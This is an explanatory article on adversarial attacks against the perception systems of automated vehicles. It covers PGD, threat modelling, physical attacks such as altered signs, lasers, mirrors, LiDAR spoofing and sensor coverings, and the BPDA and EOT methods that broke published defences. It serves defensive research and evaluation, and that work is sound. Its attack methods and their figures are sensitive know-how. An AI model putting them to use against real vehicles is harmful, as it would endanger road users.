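# Defending autonomous-driving perception against adversarial examples: why defences fail, what research is missing, and what works better than input smoothing

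## What adversarial examples are and how a driving system perceives the road

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters a photograph with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and a neural network that had classified the photograph correctly now assigns it to another class, often with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others, who also noticed that the same altered image often fools networks with different designs and training data.

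Automated vehicles rely on such networks to interpret the road. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists the tasks under threat: traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation, interpretation of laser-scanner data, trajectory prediction, and the mapping a vehicle uses to locate itself. The attacker changes only the input to the trained model, not the model itself.

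### The formal definition

Write x for the input, y for its correct label and θ for the weights of the network. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the number that training drives down: it is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. An attacker holds θ fixed and drives the loss up by altering x. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the limit on the change written out, the attacker's problem is

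maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the input x, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If the network's answer for x + δ is wrong, x + δ is an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) expresses the same idea as two conditions, that the example is close to the original input and that the network assigns it a class other than the true one. The loss version is more useful to an attacker because the loss rises gradually, while the label changes all at once.

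An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defender to make, as Athalye and colleagues point out.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Most papers use one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance. The two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. For example, an image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Researchers usually scale these to run from 0 to 1 and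 allow a maximum L-infinity norm, or budget, of 8/255 (about 0.031). Shifting every value by that amount gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1.0 on both. The first change is smaller by L-infinity but larger by L2, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

Both norms approximate which changes people would fail to notice, and Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of perceptual similarity. They also note that sensible budgets have an upper limit, because an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, leaving nothing for a classifier to recognise.

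In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may alter only a confined region, such as the area of a sticker, but may change the pixels there by any amount. A 100 × 100 pixel patch in a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel image covers 1% of the picture, but its L-infinity norm can reach 1.0, about 32 times the usual limit for faint changes. A test that holds every pixel to that limit therefore excludes patches.

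### Why small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products into a score. Suppose a positive score means "pedestrian" and a negative one means "no pedestrian". The model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.03. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.03 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.03 from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so 10,000 changes raise it by 3.0. A score of −1.5 becomes +1.5. In a logistic model, which converts scores to probabilities, the probability of a pedestrian rises from 18% to 82%.

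Goodfellow and colleagues give εmn as the general formula for the shift in the score, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows in proportion to n, while the L-infinity norm of the change to the input stays at ε.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of the shift an attacker achieves. So a camera model that handles sensor noise well can still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images, and adding random noise during training left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

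### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is not linear, but the attacker can still compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the sign of each entry of the gradient, plus or minus, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in that direction, all in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

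1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if time allows, and keep the worst result.

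Take a pixel of brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. It may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size to attack a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on such attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, which is its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. The network was the same in all three measurements, so the differences came from the effort put into the attack.

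More effort might push the figure lower still, because the loss has many separate peaks and there is no proof that PGD has reached the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the peaks had very similar heights, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a few images and two small benchmarks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that any robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true one, because someone may yet find a stronger attack. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

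### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the gradient, and the gradient needs the weights. A white-box attack assumes an attacker who has them, together with the architecture. Athalye and colleagues include knowledge of any defence as well, though not of the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at run time. (An attack designed around a known defence is an adaptive attack.)

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. Yan and Yin sort these attacks by what the attacker can observe. In a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence in each class, and the attacker tries changes to the input and sees how the scores respond. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the final class. A transfer attack can work without any output from the target, because the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it on the target.

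How much weaker an attack becomes when it is built on a substitute network depends on the substitute. Under a white-box attack with 7-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was built on a separately trained copy that had also been trained on attacks, and 86.0%, almost the clean figure, when the copy had ordinary training. A defender who tests only with attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy would therefore greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

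### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear arithmetic above is the main cause. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so many small pushes add up much as they do in a linear model. The success of a method as crude as a single signed step supported this explanation.

Later tests gave evidence against local linearity as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the input space into the regions within which a network is exactly linear. Images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That seems a little strong, since a function can cross many such regions and still be close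 to a straight line. Salvatore and colleagues also object that if networks were truly linear around an image, an attack that takes many small steps would work no better than one that takes a single large step, but it works considerably better. Mądry and colleagues found that for small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for the two methods to give similar results. Local linearity probably explains part of the effect, and more of it at small budgets than at large ones.

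The main rival explanation is that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people do not use. A small change to the image can reverse these patterns, which they call non-robust features. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns these along with features people do use, such as ears and tails.

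In their central experiment, they added a faint perturbation to each training image so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled the image with that wrong class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random and 43.7% when every class was shifted to a fixed other class, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

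How much of the accuracy came from non-robust features is debatable. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that faint traces of ordinary, robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. The fixed-shift result is harder to explain this way, because the visible features point to the wrong class and should lower accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such patterns should count as useful features unless a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

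The account is also incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that come from quirks of one classifier and don't reflect any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the two kinds as separate phenomena.

One newer explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that this is enough to create vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, changed robustness in toy models by changing superposition.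 In ResNet18, a real image network, they report only that training for robustness changes superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is weaker for real networks, where it matters most.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They sampled inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence, most of which look like noise, and estimated that these inputs spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs of one class occupy about 10 dimensions. A region that spreads across nearly all dimensions lies close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was correlated with regions of fewer dimensions, though even the most robust network's region had around 250. This correlation doesn't establish cause, and the accompanying derivation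 applies to idealised ellipsoids.

Gorton and Lewis write that there is no consensus on the mechanism, as do Salvatore and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks, as one would expect if separately trained networks pick up the same fragile patterns. Keeping a driving model's weights secret is therefore only partial protection, a conclusion that is better supported than the theories about the mechanism.

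### From sensors to steering

A driving system's cameras supply grids of pixel values, rich in colour and texture, from which software has to infer distance. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points at measured distances. Radar uses radio waves; it resolves less detail but measures relative speed directly. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) note that systems often combine these sources for greater reliability, which is called multi-sensor fusion. Tesla, they add, deliberately omits LiDAR and radar and relies on several cameras.

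In a driving system, a detector, such as one from the YOLO family, takes an image or a point cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A segmentation network labels individual pixels as road, lane marking or pavement. The formal definition of an adversarial example also applies to detectors, but the loss scores a whole set of boxes, and the wrong output can be a missing or extra box as well as a wrong class.

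A tracker then matches the boxes in one frame with those in the next and gives each object a lasting identity and a velocity. Trackers commonly wait for several consistent detections before they accept a new object, and keep an object for some frames after its detections stop, so a mistake in a single frame may not affect the later modules. A prediction module uses the tracks to estimate where other road users will go, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that errors in perception pass down this chain with little human oversight, and that fusion or trajectory planning can amplify them.

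This chain of separate components is a modular system. Engineers can inspect what the components pass to each other, such as a list of objects or a planned path, and can add a check at each handover. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained model to map sensor input to driving actions. ALVINN did this in 1988, and DAVE-2 and PilotNet revived the approach with modern networks in 2016 and 2017. More recent designs such as DriveVLM and CarLLaVA build on models that process language as well as images.

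The attacker solves the same maximisation problem in both kinds of system. In an end-to-end system, however, y is a steering angle or a trajectory rather than a class. An attack shifts that output by some amount, so testers must decide how many degrees of steering or centimetres of drift count as a failure.

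## Choosing which attackers to defend against

A threat model is a written statement of which attackers a system must withstand. For a vehicle's perception system, it covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the physical limits on the attack, such as distance, angle, light and speed. The choice matters because a detector that recognises a sign despite a sticker on it may still fail when someone shines a laser at its camera.

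Carmakers already do this kind of work through threat analysis and risk assessment, which the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes. The process usually centres on software. In an abstract for a vehicle-security symposium (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026), Woo and Lee extended it to automated driving using catalogues of attacks on AI. They identified 29% more AI-specific risks than with only STRIDE, a general checklist of software threats. The figure counts listed risks, so it doesn't show that anyone could carry out the extra attacks.

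### Goal, knowledge, access and physical limits

The attacker's goal determines what a test should measure. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, so the vehicle may not brake. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that isn't there, so the vehicle may brake hard in front of other traffic. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a systematisation of published attacks, also lists attacks that change an object's class and attacks that pull a tracker's box away from the object it follows. Some attackers may only want to slow the system down. Xia, Gao and Shi, in the USENIX programme, describe false detections that made a detector too slow for real-time use without removing its genuine detections.

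Khan and colleagues add a grey-box category between white-box and black-box, for an attacker who knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights. In their collection, black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tend to assume white-box knowledge. This pattern reflects what researchers assumed and doesn't show that an attacker needs the weights to deceive a LiDAR. Some attacks bypass the network altogether. For example, a covering that turns a camera's view to one side works whatever the weights are, so the sensor's make and position matter more to that attacker than the model does.

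Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the points of attack into the training data, the model and the input. Adversarial examples target the input, which attackers can reach in different ways. An attacker can alter a sign without going near the vehicle but has to touch a sensor to cover it. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that cameras and LiDARs are within reach from outside the car. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, consider an attacker inside the vehicle's network who disturbs the timing between camera and LiDAR data. Neither inspecting road signs nor securing the network protects against both altered signs and timing attacks.

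Whether an attack lasts long enough to matter depends on physical limits such as the vehicle's stopping distance. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it needs about 39 metres to stop. An attack that hides a stop sign only over the last 10 metres therefore comes too late to prevent a normal stop, provided the system has already stored the sign's position.

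A vehicle's speed also limits how much data an attacker can corrupt. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues) reports results at 1 to 14 metres for an attack that uses LiDAR shadows, areas from which no laser pulse returns. At 50 km/h a vehicle crosses that range in 0.94 seconds, enough time for about nine scans by a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. At 100 km/h the attacker gets four or five scans, which leaves little margin if the tracker waits for several consistent detections.

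The beams used in light-based attacks weaken with distance, and Khan and colleagues note that humidity, dust and sunlight weaken them further. A stronger beam doesn't always help the attacker, because it can overload the camera and cause artefacts that lower the detector's confidence in the false object.

A threat model for a shuttle that drives around a town at up to 50 km/h might read:

- Goal: make the shuttle miss a stop sign, or make it brake for an object that isn't there.
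- Knowledge: the make of each sensor, the general type of detector and the defences in use, but not the weights.
- Access: anything beside the road or on another vehicle, and one minute of contact with the parked shuttle, but no access to its internal network or training data.
- Physical limits: changes to a sign stay on its face; light sources stay at least 10 metres away; the shuttle approaches from 60 metres at 20 to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain.
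- Failure: the shuttle detects the sign too late for a normal stop, or brakes harder than 3 m/s² without cause.

Any choice of which attackers to defend against leaves some out. This example excludes a dishonest employee who can alter the training data, so the operator needs separate protection against that person.

### Why a pixel budget describes few attacks on a road

The perturbation budget in the formal definition suits an attacker who can write directly to the pixel values. An attacker at the roadside can change those values only indirectly, by altering an object, the light or the sensor.

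The same physical change can therefore cover very different numbers of pixels. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 15 pixels wide at 50 metres and 75 pixels wide at 10 metres. A sticker that covers the sign fills 25 times as many pixels at the nearer distance.

Movement causes a larger mismatch. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt beside it has a brightness of 60. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes some values at the edge by 140, which is 17.5 times the usual budget of 8, yet no person would notice the shift.

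In another respect, the budget is too generous. It lets the attacker change every pixel separately, including those that show the sky, and choose a new pattern for every frame. A roadside attacker usually has to choose one change in advance and hope that it works throughout the vehicle's approach.

The maximisation problem can take account of this. Let p be the physical change and P the set of changes the attacker is able to make. Let c be the conditions of one encounter, such as distance, angle, light and speed, and S(p, c) the sensor reading that results. The attacker's problem is then

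maximise the average over c of L(θ, S(p, c), y), over all p in P.

Researchers call this approach Expectation over Transformation. Gupta and Passerone describe ShapeShifter, an attack that used it to make a detector consistently misclassify altered stop signs as other objects under physical conditions.

However, an average success rate can mislead defenders. An attack that succeeds in 10% of trials may fail except when the sun is low and work every time it is, and an attacker can wait for those conditions. Test results should therefore give the success rate for each set of conditions.

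A pixel budget is still useful for comparing training methods, and it fits an attacker who has broken into the image stream. For a roadside attacker, it makes more sense to set the budget in physical units, such as the area of a sign the attacker may change, the brightness of a light at a given distance, the angle by which a covering turns the view, or the number of false LiDAR points.

### Physical routes and their outcomes

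An attacker can alter signs and road surfaces without touching the vehicle. Among the results that Gupta and Passerone collect, a road pattern that looked like dirt made a lane-centring system steer left, and posters on the road made camera-based detectors report objects that weren't there. Other patterns hid vehicles and pedestrians. Retroreflective patches made perception systems misread signs at night under the vehicle's own headlights, but were inconspicuous in daylight, so a daytime inspection might miss them. Words on a sign can also mislead a driving model that reads language.

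Light can have similar effects without leaving a physical trace. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h. In another, LEDs produced stripes in the camera image that people couldn't see on the sign itself, and the system misclassified the sign. Fake pedestrians or speed limits shown on electronic displays can make a vehicle brake sharply or speed up.

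Until recently, laser attacks on cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them difficult to use in real time. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) found in *Blinded by the beam* that a fixed laser could disrupt object detection without this adjustment. A threat model that excludes an attack because it is difficult to perform needs revision when the attack becomes easier.

An attacker who sends false signals to a LiDAR can add points where there is no object or remove points from a real one. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) reviews 19 physical attacks on LiDAR, including false signals and reflective or specially shaped objects. Its sensor comparison lists random pulse timing for most newer models but no first-generation ones. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres, so random timing makes a convincing false object harder to place, and attack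 results from an older LiDAR may not hold for a newer one.

Radar is vulnerable to similar interference. Khan and colleagues describe radio signals that made a radar detect a false obstacle, miss a real vehicle or measure its speed incorrectly.

Some attacks on LiDAR need no electronics. In work on the USENIX programme, Yahia, Alla and colleagues found that a flat mirror could add false obstacles to the data or hide real ones. A mirror of 0.18 square metres, costing under $60, made the system detect a nonexistent vehicle with 74% confidence.

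Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich introduced the covered-sensor attack in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which USENIX lists as the symposium's best paper. Their covering turns the field of view of a camera or LiDAR by a fixed angle. They tested it in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A 20° shift significantly affected the vehicle's LiDAR-based estimate of its own motion and its camera-based lane detection, and could lead the vehicle into the opposite lane.

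Object detectors stayed almost as confident as before, even though objects appeared in the wrong places. A 20° shift makes an object 20 metres straight ahead appear 6.8 metres to one side, or about two lane widths. An alarm that monitors only the detector's confidence would probably miss this. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for physical traces of the covering and for inconsistencies in the scene.

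Repeated patterns can mislead stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two images taken side by side. For each point in the left image, the software finds the matching point in the right one and measures the sideways offset d between them. The depth is then Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres, an offset of 15 pixels means a depth of 20 metres. Suppose the surface is a fence whose slats repeat every 5 pixels. A match with the neighbouring slat looks just as good, but it can give an offset of 20 pixels and a depth of 15 metres.

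Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A small pattern can be enough to exploit it. In one driving scenario, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

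The team's tests included a real vehicle at a controlled site. The September announcement gives no success rates, distances or speeds. The researchers will present the study at a conference in November. Rampazzi stresses that ordinary surroundings can cause the same error without an attacker.

The same is true of thermal cameras, which some vehicles use at night and in fog. heise online's *Study* reports that University of Florida researchers found three weaknesses in how these cameras process images, and that natural or deliberately placed heat sources can trigger them.

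A threat model should also state whether other drivers count as attackers. Emamy and colleagues, in the USENIX programme, trained a simulated attacker that could drive but not alter sensor data. On a simulated highway, it raised the victim's task failure rate by 10 percentage points. The result is preliminary, but no defence of the image or the point cloud would address this kind of attack.

### What researchers have tested

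Khan and colleagues give the clearest count of which attacks researchers have studied. They found 124 candidate papers by searching academic databases and security, vision and robotics venues, then following citations backwards and forwards. They excluded 46 as off topic after reading titles and abstracts, and 30 more after reading the full papers, which left 48 studies from 2019 to 2025.

Of these, 17 attack cameras, 17 LiDAR, 7 radar and 7 multi-sensor fusion. Forty-one of the 48 manipulate the sensor's input rather than a later stage of processing. Three concern backdoors planted during training, which are a different threat from adversarial examples.

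Khan and colleagues identify three gaps in this research:

- Few studies attack several sensors together. Even among the seven on fusion, some manipulate only one kind of sensor.
- No study examines an attack that degrades perception gradually, for example by slowly corrupting a LiDAR's calibration. The published attacks aim for an immediate error.
- Most evaluations rely on recorded datasets or simulation. Khan and colleagues count 15 studies with real-world tests, and fewer that cover varied weather and lighting.

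Their count of 15 may rest on a stricter standard that they don't state, because their summary table appears to list real-world conditions, such as time of day or weather, for more than 15 studies. Their simulated attack on camera and LiDAR together also falls into the third gap, because it inserts false data into recorded scenes.

They give four causes for the gaps. Attacks on several sensors require precise synchronisation, expensive equipment and commercial fusion software that academics can rarely access. Many researchers also assume that fusion is secure because it is redundant, and 16 of the 48 studies propose it as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. Simulators can't reproduce effects such as an overloaded camera or the timing of LiDAR pulses, while real tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and costly vehicles. Finally, the work requires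 expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and few research groups have all three.

These causes are plausible, and the argument about cost explains a good deal. But Khan and colleagues inferred them from reading the papers and didn't survey researchers or compare budgets, so the relative importance of the four causes is unknown.

The selection rules also shape the counts. Khan and colleagues required an experiment showing that an attack was feasible, so they excluded purely theoretical work and papers that only propose a defence. They also left out drones, indoor robots, venues with little peer review and everything from before 2019. None of the 48 titles mentions stereo depth, thermal cameras, covered sensors or models that read language. The review also can't include companies' unpublished tests. The counts therefore show where academics have published,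 and a low number for radar doesn't mean radar is hard to attack.

### Whether anyone has attacked a vehicle in public use

In a USENIX keynote, Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, notes that researchers have repeatedly taken remote control of ordinary passenger cars, but that there is little evidence of similar attacks outside research. In another keynote in the same programme, Weimerskirch, of Block Harbor Cybersecurity, says that confirmed security incidents remain largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning, the alteration of a car's engine software.

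Neither summary mentions a malicious attack on the perception of a vehicle in public use. But both concern automotive security in general, so they are indirect evidence and don't rule one out. The studies Khan and colleagues collected can't show whether such an attack has happened either, since all of them are researchers' own experiments. Gupta and Passerone cite a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and an Uber vehicle's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona as reasons to improve vision systems, but they attribute neither to an attacker.

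How much the lack of reported attacks proves depends on how likely investigators are to notice one. Khan and colleagues cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024. If, hypothetically, investigators had examined all 617 and found no attacks, and they never missed one, the statistical rule of three would put the share of crashes involving an attack at no more than 3/617, or about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. If they would notice only one attack in ten, the limit would rise to about 5%. Crash records also omit any attack that caused sudden braking or a missed sign without a collision.

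The chance of noticing differs between routes, as the table shows.

| Route | Contact with vehicle? | Physical evidence afterwards | Similar effect without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign or road surface | No | The altered surface | Dirt, wear or damage |
| Projected light | No | None once the light is off | Reflected sunlight, shadows |
| False LiDAR or radar signals | No | None outside the sensor data | Interference from other sensors |
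| Mirror | No | The mirror, until someone removes it | Glass and polished surfaces |
| Covered sensor | Yes | The covering, until someone removes it | A misaligned sensor |
| Repeated pattern | No | None if someone projected it | Fences and other regular structures |

For several of these routes, an investigator would need the raw sensor data from just before the event, and might still struggle to tell an attack from bad luck.

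The absence of reported attacks outside research may reflect a lack of motive, since someone who makes a stranger's car brake usually gains nothing, while a car thief profits directly. But Weimerskirch expects AI to lower the skill and cost that attacks require and to make previously unattractive systems worth attacking. A low rate of past attacks is therefore weak evidence about the future, especially if more vehicles come to drive without a person ready to take over.

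Without a reliable estimate of how often attacks happen, a defender has to rank attackers by how difficult and expensive their attacks are and how much harm they could do. Attacks that need no contact, no inside knowledge and little money belong near the top. So do attacks with natural counterparts, such as repeated patterns and reflected sunlight, because the vehicle will encounter these even if nobody attacks it. An attack that needs precise aim at a fast-moving car can rank lower only while tests on the current sensors confirm that it is still difficult.

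## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

To find out whether a defence would stop the attackers in its threat model, researchers usually attack the defended model and measure its robust accuracy. The result depends on the attack, and many published defences looked strong only because researchers had tested them with attacks designed for undefended models. Other researchers then broke them with attacks designed around each defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this cycle as persistent after more than a decade of work.

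One of the most common causes of overestimated robustness is what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. PGD needs a gradient that points towards adversarial examples, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing those examples. PGD then fails and the robust accuracy looks high, but an attacker who gets a usable gradient another way can still fool the model.

A roadside attacker probably doesn't have a car's weights, but hiding the gradient still offers little protection because black-box attacks don't need it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and query it. They also reject limits on computing time, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Such limits make even less sense for an altered road sign, which an attacker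 can prepare over weeks.

### Three ways to hide a gradient, and how attackers recover it

A computer finds the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. If one step has no usable slope, the gradient is useless.

Shattered gradients come from a step whose slope is missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest 10 before the network receives the image. A pixel at 104 becomes 100, and still does if the attacker nudges it to 103 or 104.5. The slope of the rounding step is zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

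The remedy is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. Write g for the defence's processing step and f for the rest of the model. If g(x) is close to x, as it is with rounding, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The approximation is then

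gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

In the example, the attacker works out how the loss changes around a brightness of 100. If the loss rises with brightness, PGD moves the pixel up by 2, from 104 to 106. The defence rounds 106 to 110, so a change of 2 in the image becomes a change of 10 in the network's input.

The attacker has to run the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

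Computer arithmetic can also shatter a gradient by accident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a network whose highest class score was near 0 and whose other scores were near −200. Converting these scores to probabilities involves computing e⁻²⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and the gradient of the usual loss disappears. Attacks using that loss had left the network with 24% accuracy. An attack that instead measured the distance to each class's target, which is how the network itself chooses a class, reduced accuracy to under 0.5%. The problem recurred in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), where networks trained on voting data gave zero gradients for numerical reasons and a modified loss overcame this.

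Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random choice says little about the next. The attacker can use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the same averaging that physical attacks use to cope with changing distance and light. Here the average runs over the defence's own random choices t:

gradient of the average of f(t(x)) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of the gradients of f(t(x)) over n random draws of t.

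Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is +1, and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw has the right sign 58% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so it has the right sign 98% of the time. An attacker needs far fewer draws against some defences. For a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

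Exploding or vanishing gradients come from defences that process an image in a long loop, feeding each round's output into the next. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the rounds, which can make the gradient too large or too small for PGD to use. Over 100 rounds, a slope of 0.5 per round gives a product of about 10⁻³⁰, and a slope of 1.5 gives about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The attacker can avoid the loop by a change of variable, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image x as h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only images the defence g leaves unchanged, and searches over z instead of over all images. Because g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not involve the loop. BPDA can also work here, with a stand-in for the entire loop.

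Ordinary driving software can hide gradients even when it wasn't designed as a defence. A detector's confidence threshold and a tracker's requirement for consistent detections are all-or-nothing steps. A tester who runs PGD on the final output of the whole system may therefore get a zero gradient and overestimate its robustness.

### What happened when researchers retested published defences

Athalye and colleagues retested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke one of these seven partly and the other six completely or almost completely, each under the threat model in its own paper. Two of the six kept 5% and 9% accuracy.

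"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed randomly resizing and padding each image, and dismissed as "computationally impossible" an attack that covered many more of the random choices than it tested. Such an attack, using expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when it counted as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

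Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under its own white-box attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool, probably because the combined model was trained against the paper's own weak attack.

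The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which accounts for the 47%, and a variant of it that came with much weaker claims. Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute the claims for either.

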